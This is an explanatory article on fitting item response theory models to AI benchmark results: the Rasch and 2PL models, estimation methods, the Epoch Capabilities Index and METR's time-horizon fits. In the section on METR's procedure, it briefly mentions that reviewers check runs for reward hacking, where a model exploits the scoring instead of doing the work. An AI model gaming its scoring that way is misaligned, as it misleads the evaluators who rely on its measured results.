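# Item response theory fits for AI task difficulty and model ability, and why tasks near 50% success matter most

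## Putting AI models and tasks on one scale

Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing. It places the people who take a test and the questions on the test along one scale. Each person gets a number for ability, each question gets a number for difficulty, and the gap between the two sets the chance of a correct answer. Large exams such as the Graduate Record Examination rely on it. In recent years AI evaluators have borrowed the method, with AI models in place of the students and benchmark tasks in place of the exam questions. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI models.)

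They borrowed it because percentages, the usual way to report a test result, are surprisingly hard to compare.

### What a percentage leaves out

If one AI model passes 73% of the tasks on one test and another passes 50% of the tasks on a different test, we can't tell from these scores which model is better, because the first test may have been easier. Testers have long known about this problem. Lord (1951), in *A Theory of Test Scores and Their Relation to the Trait Measured*, started from the problem that the peculiarities of a test's questions can sharply change the distribution of scores. *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement* sets out the ideal that it should not matter which questions a person took, and that two people should be comparable even if they took entirely different tests.

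*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) separates scoring from measuring. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is a score, and people trust it as a temperature because they understand how mercury expands. A model's raw percentage on a test is also a score, but no comparable theory links a two-point gap, such as 86% versus 84% on MMLU (a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models), to a difference in capability.

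Giving all the models the same test helps to compare them only if its difficulty suits them. If the tasks are so easy that every model passes nearly all of them, or so hard that every model fails nearly all of them, models of different ability get similar scores. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, say that benchmarks now saturate (the best models reach the top of the range) too quickly to allow a meaningful comparison between GPT-2, from 2019, and Claude 3.7, from 2025. A test can also be too hard to separate weaker models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that most of its proof tasks separate mid-tier models very well and several separate the top ones, but none separates the much weaker ones well.

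A percentage also doesn't distinguish between tasks. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a question nearly every model gets right counts as much as one that many models get right and many get wrong.

### The answer from educational testing

Frederic Lord, the American psychometrician behind the 1951 paper, analyzed questions one at a time. *The Rasch Paradigm*, an informal account on a psychometrics blog, describes him plotting the share of people who got a question right against their total score. The result was close to a normal ogive, the S-shaped curve that comes from adding up the area under a bell curve. The mathematics required more computation than the computers of 1950 could handle, so the idea went unused for a while.

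In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published *Probabilistic Models for Some Intelligence and Attainment Tests*, which used the logistic curve in place of the normal ogive. Allan Birnbaum, in chapters he wrote for Lord and Melvin Novick's 1968 textbook, developed a logistic version for questions that differ in how sharply they separate people. With the right rescaling, the two curves differ by no more than about one percentage point anywhere. Rasch's contribution was the requirement that a comparison between two people should not depend on which questions they answered. His formula was not new, as Truong and Koyejo note.

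The logistic curve is easiest to understand through odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that passes a task 80% of the time has odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 1.39 for an 80% chance of success, 0 for 50% and −1.39 for 20%.

Why bother with the logarithm? A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, whereas ability minus difficulty can come out as any number at all. *Solving Measurement Problems with the Rasch Model* gives this as the reason for not using the difference as a probability directly. Log-odds can also take any value, so the Rasch model sets the two equal:

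log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

The logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), turns log-odds back into a probability. That gives the usual form of the Rasch model:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model one unit below a task has a 27% chance of passing it. The chance is 50% when the model is level with the task, 73% when it is one unit above, and 88% when it is two units above. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.72, but adds fewer percentage points as the chance approaches 100%.

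Suppose the model that passed 73% took a test whose tasks all had a difficulty of −1, and the model that passed 50% took a test whose tasks all had a difficulty of 1. The first model's ability is then 0, one unit above the difficulty of its tasks, and the second model's ability is 1, equal to the difficulty of its tasks. The second model is stronger despite its lower pass rate. On a new task of difficulty 1, the formula predicts a 27% chance of success for the first model and 50% for the second. This comparison requires putting the difficulties of both tests on a shared scale, which takes some overlap between the tests, such as models that attempted both.

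The formula also allows the comparison that Rasch wanted. On any single task, the ratio between two models' odds of success depends only on their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out. For the two models above, the ratio is 2.72 both on a task of difficulty 1, where their chances are 50% and 27%, and on a task of difficulty 3, where their chances are 12% and 5%. Rasch called this property specific objectivity. Real tasks have it only to the extent that the formula fits them.

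### Tasks with different slopes

In the Rasch model every task has the same slope, meaning that the chance of success changes equally fast as ability and difficulty move apart. Real tasks vary. On some, a slightly better model does much better. On others, luck, vague instructions or an unrelated skill blurs the result. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, gives each task its own slope a, which testers also call its discrimination:

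p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

With a = 1 everywhere, this is the Rasch model again. The effect of changing the slope is easy to tabulate:

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance at slope 0.5 | Chance at slope 1 | Chance at slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |

Fits for multiple-choice tests often include one more number per question, the minimum success rate from guessing, about 25% with four options. This number is mostly unnecessary for software tasks that a model has to carry out.

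Because tasks can have different slopes under the 2PL, a model's estimated ability depends on which tasks it passes, whereas under the Rasch model it depends only on how many. The position paper *Position* (2025) warns that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates. For example, if two tasks have difficulty 0 but one has slope 2 and the other has slope 0.5, a model that passes only the steep task gets a best-fitting ability of about 0.86. A model that passes only the shallow task gets about −0.86, even though both models score 50%.

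Testers have argued for decades about whether to let slopes differ between tasks. Followers of Rasch would discard a task with an odd slope as faulty because it prevents a clean comparison between test-takers. The other camp, as Truong and Koyejo describe it, thinks a statistical model should describe the data it has, and that discarding awkward tasks wastes information. The second view has a clear practical advantage for AI, because long realistic tasks are expensive to build. But each extra slope must be estimated from the same results.

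The Rasch model, which uses one number per AI model and one per question, works tolerably well for such a simple formula, though it leaves a good deal unexplained. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues fitted it to 183 language models and more than 78,000 questions from 22 datasets, then tested its predictions on answers they had held back. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the fit had given the correct answer the higher chance of being right about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

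They also found that when all the AI models take the same test, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as their average scores. On one dataset, the correlation between the two measures was 0.99. Fitting the Rasch model therefore adds nothing if an evaluator only wants to rank AI models that took the same test. It is useful when the AI models have taken different tasks, or when the evaluator wants to know about the tasks themselves.

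*Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a common format for evaluation results, gives an example of the latter. It fits one scale to results from several datasets, including GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and Wordle Arena, a word game. The Wordle examples were generally harder and varied more in difficulty. The paper takes this as a sign that GPQA may go quickly from hard to saturated, while Wordle Arena keeps producing difficult cases. Such an early warning is useful, but it relies on the strong assumption that a single number can represent skill at both science and word puzzles.

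### Why 50% is the reference point

When ability equals difficulty, the gap between them is zero, and multiplying it by any slope still gives zero. The chance of success is therefore 50% whatever the task's slope, as the middle row of the table shows. For any other chance of success, the required gap depends on the slope. To have an 80% chance, a model must be 2.77 units above a task of slope 0.5, 1.39 units above a task of slope 1, and 0.69 units above a task of slope 2. The curve is also steepest at the 50% point, which strongly affects how precisely a task can measure a model's ability.

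Defining difficulty as the ability that gives a 50% chance of success is a convention. A tester could use 80% instead. That would raise every difficulty in the Rasch model by 1.39 without changing any predictions.

It also does not mean that work which fails half the time is useful. METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do, has had to repeat this about its own 50% figures. In a note on the limits of those figures, METR (2026) points out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, for instance when reliability is critical and the result is hard to check.

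### Tasks, runs and the 50% time horizon

In METR's figures, a task is a self-contained piece of work with a clear test of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it should also be hard to split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A run is one attempt at a task by an AI agent, and it ends in success or failure. METR makes six runs per task. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. People mostly refer to the agent by the language model's name.

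An AI model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its fitted chance of success is 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. Human time is thus the measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) therefore treats the method as item response theory tied to an external scale, which gives the result in minutes and hours.

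What 50% success means depends on how task difficulty is measured. GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, measured by how long tasks take people. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded on every run for around a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the 50% mostly reflects a mix of tasks that are easy for GPT-5 and tasks that are beyond it, and only partly reflects chance variation between runs of the same task. A fit that estimated difficulty from AI results would place the easy and hard tasks far apart on the scale, even though they take people similar amounts of time.

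### Who relies on these scales

Evaluators are the most direct users. METR prioritizes measurements that inform assessments of the risks from autonomous AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports its latest round, which covers abilities that could speed up AI research. Kwa and colleagues note that many leading AI developers have also committed to basing their safeguards on measured capabilities. The research group Epoch AI publishes a related scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks but isn't tied to how long tasks take humans.

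Forecasters also use time horizon estimates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January, mainly from the past trend, that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she judged her software forecasts much too conservative. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, has built a timelines model that depends heavily on an assumption about how the growth of time horizons will accelerate. According to METR, changing that assumption can move the model's date for the first fully automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

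## Estimating abilities and difficulties together

The examples so far took the difficulty of each task as given. In practice, an evaluator has only a table of successes and failures, and has to estimate the abilities and difficulties from it together. The two depend on each other, since a task counts as hard if strong models fail it, and a model counts as strong if it passes hard tasks. Estimating both is possible because a decent-sized table holds many more results than unknowns. With 100 AI models and 500 tasks, there are 50,000 results and only 600 numbers to find.

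### Three models and four tasks

The Stanford AIMS Lab calls the starting table a response matrix. It has a row for each AI model and a column for each task, and some entries may be missing. Here is a small invented one, with 1 for success and 0 for failure:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
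| Model C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Models that passed | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |

The Rasch model has seven unknowns here, three abilities and four difficulties. Any guess at their values gives a probability for each of the twelve results in the table. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood, which is the probability of getting exactly this table if the guess were right. Maximum likelihood means choosing the values that make the likelihood as large as possible.

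A simple first guess sets every ability and difficulty to zero. Each of the twelve results then has a 50% chance, so the likelihood of all twelve is 0.5^12, or 1 in 4,096.

To improve the guess, compare the passes it predicts with the passes in the table. Model A should have passed two tasks and passed three, so its ability has to go up. A standard rule for the size of the step (Newton's method) divides the gap by the sum of p × (1 − p) over the model's results. For model A that is 1 / (4 × 0.25), so its ability rises to 1. Model C's falls to −1 and model B's stays at 0. Tasks 1 and 2 each had 1.5 expected passes and got 2, so their difficulty drops to −0.67, while tasks 3 and 4 rise to 0.67. With these new numbers model A should pass 2.85 tasks, which is still short of 3, so its ability goes up a bit more. After a few rounds all the expected totals match the real ones and the search stops:

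| | Chance on tasks 1 and 2 (difficulty −0.87) | Chance on tasks 3 and 4 (difficulty 0.87) | Expected passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (ability 1.29) | 90% | 60% | 3 |
| Model B (ability 0) | 71% | 29% | 2 |
| Model C (ability −1.29) | 40% | 10% | 1 |

The likelihood is now about 1 in 620, which is 6.6 times as large as under the first guess. It is still small because any particular pattern of twelve uncertain results is unlikely.

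Model B failed an easy task but passed a hard one. This doesn't affect the Rasch estimates, which depend only on the totals. A 2PL fit could account for it by giving the tasks different slopes, but with four extra unknowns and only twelve results, it would likely fit noise.

### Joint, marginal and Bayesian fits

The procedure above is joint maximum likelihood. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) used it in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* to set difficulties for test prompts on refusal, instruction-following and sycophancy, based on nine reference models that attempted each prompt 40 times.

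Joint maximum likelihood has a well-known bias in its task estimates. *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE*, an online statistics lesson, explains that adding test-takers does not remove the bias, because each one adds another ability to estimate. Suppose there are two tasks, and three quarters of the models that pass exactly one of them pass task 1. Models that pass both or neither provide no information about the gap in difficulty. Under the Rasch model, the odds of 3 to 1 depend only on that gap, which must be ln 3, or 1.10. The joint fit places each model that passes exactly one task halfway between the two tasks and estimates a gap of 2.20, which is twice the correct value no matter how many models are added.

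The exaggeration shrinks as tests get longer, and hardly affects the order of the tasks. When Wang and colleagues compared their joint fit with the marginal method described next, the rank correlation between the two sets of difficulties was at least 0.991 in every category.

Marginal maximum likelihood estimates the task parameters by averaging over a population of abilities instead of estimating each one (Briggs, *Item Parameter Estimation via MMLE/EM*). It usually assumes that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each row of the table, the computer calculates the probability of that row at many possible abilities and takes a weighted average. *Microstate Response Model* (2026), which calls this the standard method for estimating task parameters, uses 41 points along the curve. The averages depend only on the tasks' difficulties and slopes, so the computer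 can search for the best values of those alone. It then holds those values fixed and estimates the abilities.

A Bayesian fit starts with a prior for every unknown, which is a distribution of the values that seem plausible before any results come in. Combining the priors with the likelihood gives an updated distribution, usually as thousands of random draws. From these, the evaluator gets a best estimate and a range for every ability and difficulty.

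*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation tools across 18,000 simulated conditions based on six real benchmarks. The classical tools could become too slow to run on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and task estimates when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. These conditions are common in AI evaluation. School exams have thousands of students and perhaps fifty questions, whereas AI benchmarks have far more questions and far fewer test-takers, many of which are versions of each other.

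### Fixing the zero and the unit

The predictions depend only on the differences between abilities and difficulties, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty in the worked example would leave them unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine where zero is, and the evaluator has to choose. The worked example set the average ability to zero, but setting the average difficulty, or the difficulty of one familiar task, to zero would work just as well.

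The scale also needs a unit. The Rasch model sets it by fixing all slopes at 1. If slopes can vary, doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves every predicted success probability unchanged, so the fit needs another convention. One option, used in *Item-response theory models*, a guide to the statistical software Stan, is to fix the center and spread of the abilities.

An ability of 1.5 in one fit therefore can't be compared with 1.2 in another without a link between the scales, which shared tasks can provide. Suppose two evaluators fit the Rasch model to different tests with one task in common, and this task has a difficulty of 0.5 on the first scale and −1 on the second. Adding 1.5 to every ability and difficulty on the second scale aligns it with the first. Relying on a single shared task is risky, though. With ten, an evaluator can average the shifts, and a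 task whose shift is far from the rest probably worked differently in the two tests, for example because one evaluator gave the models better tools.

A joint fit to the combined table links the tests automatically, and missing entries drop out of the likelihood. Shared models can also link two tests, and tests 1 and 3 need no overlap with each other if test 2 overlaps with both. But if the table splits into two blocks with no model or task in common, shifting every ability and difficulty in one block by the same amount does not change the likelihood, so comparisons between the blocks are meaningless.

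### Perfect scores and unsolved tasks

Suppose we add a model D to the worked example and it passes all four tasks. With the difficulties found above, an ability of 2 gives its perfect record a probability of 51%, an ability of 4 gives 90%, and an ability of 6 gives 99%. Every increase in ability makes the record more probable, so the maximum-likelihood estimate goes to infinity. Similarly, if every model fails a task, the results show that it is too hard for those models but put no upper limit on its difficulty, so the difficulty estimate also goes to infinity. The estimates go to negative infinity for the ability of a model that fails every task and the difficulty of a task that every model passes.

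Slope estimates can also grow without limit. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that this happens when all the stronger models pass a question and all the weaker ones fail it, because the best-fitting curve is then a vertical step. This is more likely with few test-takers.

One remedy is to remove the rows and columns that cause the problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed questions on which all their models got the same result, since these carry no information about differences between the models. Wang and colleagues were stricter and kept a prompt only if at least one of their nine reference models passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. Such filtering is fine for separating the models being compared, but it is less suitable for studying the hardest tasks, since a task that no model solves today may be the most useful one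 next year.

The other remedy is a prior that treats extreme values as less likely. With a bell-curve prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, model D's most plausible ability is finite, at 1.12. If the prior has a standard deviation of 3 instead, the estimate rises to 2.78, even though the data are the same four successes. Those successes show that model D is probably good, but the prior mostly determines how high the estimate is. Priors also pull the estimates for models with ordinary records toward the prior's mean. Under the narrower prior, model A drops from 1.29 to 0.55.

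Priors more clearly improve the estimates of slopes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the 2PL to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models. To test the fit, they split the models into halves and fitted each half separately. They then took the 25 questions with the steepest slopes in one half and checked how much of that steepness remained in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, only 28% remained without priors, so most of the apparent steepness of those questions had been luck. With priors, 68% remained.

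### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most ambitious scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers AI models from several years and many different tests. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Its formula is the 2PL with whole benchmarks in place of tasks:

score = logistic(slope × (capability − benchmark difficulty))

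The score is the share of the benchmark that a model gets right, from 0 to 1. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are very different:

| ECI of the model | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
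| 130 | 23% | 4% |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty more sharply, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

The numbers around 150 come from two anchor models. Epoch AI defines Claude 3.5 Sonnet as 130 and GPT-5 as 150, and stretches the fitted scale to match. Two fixed points settle both the zero and the unit. The anchors have no uncertainty by definition, and the ranges for all other models describe their position relative to these two. In the original paper, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65, because Ho and colleagues had set the zero and the unit with a benchmark instead, a set of commonsense puzzles called WinoGrande. Nothing about GPT-5 changed in between. An ECI of 150 does not mean 15% more capable than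 130, any more than 30 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as 15. (Methods such as BRIDGE try to give fitted difficulties a meaning by tying them to human task times.)

The paper used least squares, which minimizes the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty that works much like a prior. Epoch AI's current version is Bayesian. It estimates how much scores scatter on each benchmark and gives every model a 90% range. The priors on capability and difficulty are flat and very wide, so they would do little to limit the estimated capability of a model with only perfect scores. Epoch AI instead excludes such models by requiring at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

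All models and benchmarks go into one fit, so adding a benchmark can slightly shift the ability estimates of old models, even if nobody has retested them.

### What the Rosetta Stone paper found

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the table of models and benchmarks was empty. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, since such models do little to link the benchmarks together. The resulting order was sensible, with GPT-5 highest at 2.65, followed by o3 and Grok 4 at 2.51, and the original GPT-4 much lower at 1.60.

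A plausible ranking is a fairly weak test of the fit. The trend over time is more interesting because the fit did not use release dates. The best models' capability rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. No single benchmark covers a wide enough range of ability to show this trend.

Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the rate of progress and found one around spring 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. I would be careful about relying on that result alone, because on simulated data with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for a closer look.

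The difficulty estimates are less reliable at the hard end of the scale. The newest benchmarks had few high scores, so most of their data sat on the flat bottom of the curve, and the authors think the fit somewhat overestimated their difficulty. Unsolved tasks have a more severe form of the same problem. A benchmark on which models score 2% is clearly hard for them, but it is difficult to tell from that score how much better a model has to be to reach 50%.

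### What gets lost when benchmarks replace tasks

Epoch AI works with whole benchmarks because many developers publish only a total score, and requiring results for each question would have drastically shrunk the collection. However, total scores leave out much of the information that results for each question would provide.

A benchmark's slope depends on both how sharply each task separates models and how widely the task difficulties are spread, while a task-level fit estimates these separately. Suppose one benchmark's tasks all have a difficulty of 0, and another has half its tasks at −2 and half at 2, all with slope 1. A model with ability 0 scores 50% on both, but a model with ability 1 scores 73% on the first and only 61% on the second. From the totals, the second benchmark looks less discriminating because its difficulties are more spread out, even though each of its tasks separates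 models just as sharply.

Totals also don't show which tasks a model passed. Two models that both score 60% may have solved the same tasks or quite different ones, and a question with a wrong answer key looks like one that is too hard. With task-level results, an evaluator could at least notice that strong models fail the miskeyed question as often as weak ones.

Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark arbitrarily into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence on the fit, although the underlying answers are the same. MMLU, with about 16,000 questions, counts as one benchmark. In a task-level fit, the number of benchmarks would not matter, but the number of questions in MMLU would, so someone would still have to decide how much MMLU should influence the scale.

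### Is one number enough?

All of this assumes that a single number can describe an AI model, which is only partly true. If a model is excellent at code and poor at reading charts, its predicted score will be too low on a coding benchmark and too high on a chart-reading one.

Multidimensional item response theory gives each model several abilities. With two, the formula becomes

log-odds of success = slope 1 × ability 1 + slope 2 × ability 2 − difficulty

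Each question has its own pair of slopes, so it can depend on one ability, the other, or both. (The difficulty here is no longer the 50% point for a single ability, since a model can make up for weakness in one with strength in the other.)

*BenchMIRT*, published in September 2026 by the non-profit AI institute Ai2, applies this approach to 100 language models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. The fit used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. It recovered two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as safety and general reasoning, and they found the same two when they repeated the analysis from scratch.

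Some benchmarks didn't fit their usual categories. People usually count BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, as a safety test, but its scores correlated much more with general reasoning. One of its questions involves a grandfather and a grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model can get it wrong through prejudice or by losing track of who is who. Better reasoners scored worse on WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge in areas such as biology, because it rewards models for not providing that knowledge.

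Other work on safety tests also finds more than one dimension. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities on their eight benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, so those that scored high on one kind of test often scored low on another. Even a single benchmark can measure more than one dimension. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports that one dimension is too weak to account for results on HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, though its analysis couldn't establish what the extra dimensions represent.

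This does less damage to a capability scale like the ECI than it may seem to. Ten of the 16 benchmarks in BenchMIRT came from a safety suite and six from general reasoning, so it is not very surprising that the two dimensions were safety and general reasoning. Ai2 says that a different mix of tests could reveal different dimensions. Developers also partly choose how readily a model refuses, but they don't choose to make it bad at mathematics. None of the 38 benchmarks in the Rosetta Stone paper tested refusal.

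Epoch AI's own *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* poses the more relevant challenge. It broke the scores behind the ECI into independent components. The largest accounted for about half of the variation and gave similar positive weights to most benchmarks, as a general capability should. A second, borderline significant component gave positive weight to tasks in which a model operates software or works as an agent, and negative weight to vision and very hard mathematics. Anthropic's models had the five highest scores on this second component, and OpenAI's had the five lowest.

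The errors in the Rosetta Stone fit show the same thing. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the fit predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, a benchmark that relies on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

### How far one number gets you

Despite these errors, the single number accounts for most of the variation in actual scores. Ho and colleagues found that the average R², the share of that variation the predictions explain, was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The capability numbers also track METR's time horizons closely, although the fit used no information about task length.

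Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* provides a simpler check that doesn't use item response theory. It compares how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If coding and mathematics were largely separate abilities, the correlation across categories should be much lower. The median correlation between a benchmark and the ECI is 0.90, but this is weaker evidence because those benchmarks are used to calculate the ECI.

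Extra dimensions don't always improve predictions either. Ai2 reports that plain average scores are slightly better than BenchMIRT at predicting how models will rank on questions left out of the fit. BenchMIRT is more useful for explaining what the questions measure.

General progress over time could explain the high correlations, though. AI models have improved at nearly everything at once, so test scores will correlate strongly in any collection of models that runs from 2019 to 2025. Almost any benchmark can separate GPT-2 from Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI warns about this and notes that correlations may be weaker among models released close together. In an Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that when fits ignore model size, the dominant factor they extract appears to be largely a stand-in for size. Larger models do better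 on most benchmarks, but this doesn't prove that they have one underlying ability.

The post on Claudiness distinguishes a "deep" world, where a single ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, from a "contingent" one, where developers improve many separate abilities in parallel because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Which is true hardly matters for measuring past progress, but it matters a great deal for prediction, because in the contingent world a high ECI is weak evidence that a model will do well on a kind of task no developer has worked on.

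The single number is therefore most useful for comparing models that are far apart. In the Rosetta Stone fit, a year of progress corresponded to 0.55 units, while the ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of each other. For someone choosing between two of those ten, the models' particular strengths may well matter more than their order on the scale. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In its example, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model at 160, but less well on the rest.

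## The time horizon as a logistic fit on human time

An ECI score is meaningful only relative to Epoch AI's two anchor models. METR avoids this dependence by using the logarithm of each task's human time as its difficulty, so it has to estimate only the AI models' positions on that scale.

### Difficulty set in advance

Kwa and colleagues give the chance that an AI model succeeds at a task as

p = logistic(b × (ln h − ln t))

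where t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b is its slope. This is the 2PL formula with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten hours to twenty. Nguyen and Fithian have since relaxed the assumption that such steps are equally hard for AI all along the scale.

Because human times fix the task difficulties, each AI model is fitted separately. Adding a new model can't change the estimates for old ones, whereas it can with the ECI. A task that no model has solved still has a finite difficulty, which a joint fit could give it only with a prior. But the fit can't correct a wrong human time, however many AI results conflict with it.

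Each AI model has its own slope here, whereas in the 2PL the slope varies by task. As a result, two models' curves can cross, and which model is better then depends on the success rate required. Suppose one model has a horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.5, and another has a horizon of 6 hours and a slope of 0.9. The first has the longer horizon at 50% success, but at 80% success it can handle tasks of about 38 minutes, compared with 77 minutes for the second.

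The formula also sets no minimum success rate to account for guessing, although some of the shortest tasks are multiple choice. According to Kwa and colleagues, this omission affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

### The tasks and their human times

METR's task suite of January 2026, TH1.1, has 228 tasks, up from 170 in the original. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the change: METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. They come from three collections:

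| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Choosing which of four files probably contains a password |
| HCAST | 157 | About 1 minute to 30 hours | Writing a script to convert data between formats (56 minutes); speeding up a trading simulator with custom GPU code (8 hours) |
| RE-Bench | 5 | 8 hours | Repairing a language model with scrambled word representations |

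Many tasks are variants of each other, such as making a 3-by-3 crossword and a 5-by-5 one. METR groups these variants into families. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) counts 79 families in TH1.1.

For HCAST, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, with bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the human time is two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted AI success better than the ordinary average did, which makes sense because people's times on a task are roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale.

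METR's staff timed the SWAA tasks with a purpose-built web app because the usual setup adds seconds or even tens of seconds of overhead, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds. In RE-Bench, people had a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could, so the human time is always eight hours. An AI model succeeds if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on the task.

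METR estimates the human time for tasks without a successful timed attempt. These include 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the times at the top of the scale rely mostly on judgment.

### From runs to a curve

Many tasks are pass or fail. On tasks scored between 0 and 1, a model passes if it reaches the score that people had to reach. Kwa and colleagues also tried using the scores directly, but thought that this overstated recent models' horizons, because averaging a score of 0.5 is easier than matching a person half the time.

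METR's data mostly have eight runs per task, and its current procedure uses six. Reviewers also check the runs for reward hacking, where a model gets a good score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. METR estimates that the whole process takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks per model.

Each task then gets a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. In a family of four, each task counts half, so the family counts as two tasks. A family of 20 counts as about 4.5. This is a compromise between counting all 20 variants fully and counting them as one task. In a research note from March 2026, METR reports that dropping the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

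The fit then chooses the h and b that maximize the weighted log-likelihood:

sum over tasks of w × (S × ln p + (1 − S) × ln(1 − p))

Here w is the task's weight, S is the share of runs that succeeded, and p is the chance from the formula above. Because S is a share, extra runs make it more accurate but don't give the task more weight. (Until March 2026 METR's code also contained a regularization mistake, which made the curves slightly too shallow.)

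At the best values, two totals match between the predictions and the data. One is the weighted number of successes, as in the Rasch model. The other is the same sum with each success multiplied by the log of the task's length, so it matters which tasks the model passed as well as how many. Suppose a model makes eight runs at each of four tasks, all with weight 1:

| Human time | Successful runs | Observed success rate | Fitted chance |
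|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7 of 8 | 88% | 87% |
| 1 hour | 5 of 8 | 63% | 65% |
| 4 hours | 3 of 8 | 38% | 35% |
| 16 hours | 1 of 8 | 13% | 13% |

The best fit has a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.9, though no task in the example takes exactly that long. The horizon is a point on the fitted curve, so METR can report one at a length where it has few or no tasks.

### The bootstrap

METR estimates a range for the horizon with a bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by resampling the old data. The computer draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within each chosen family and runs within each chosen task. It then recomputes the weights, refits the curve and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the range.

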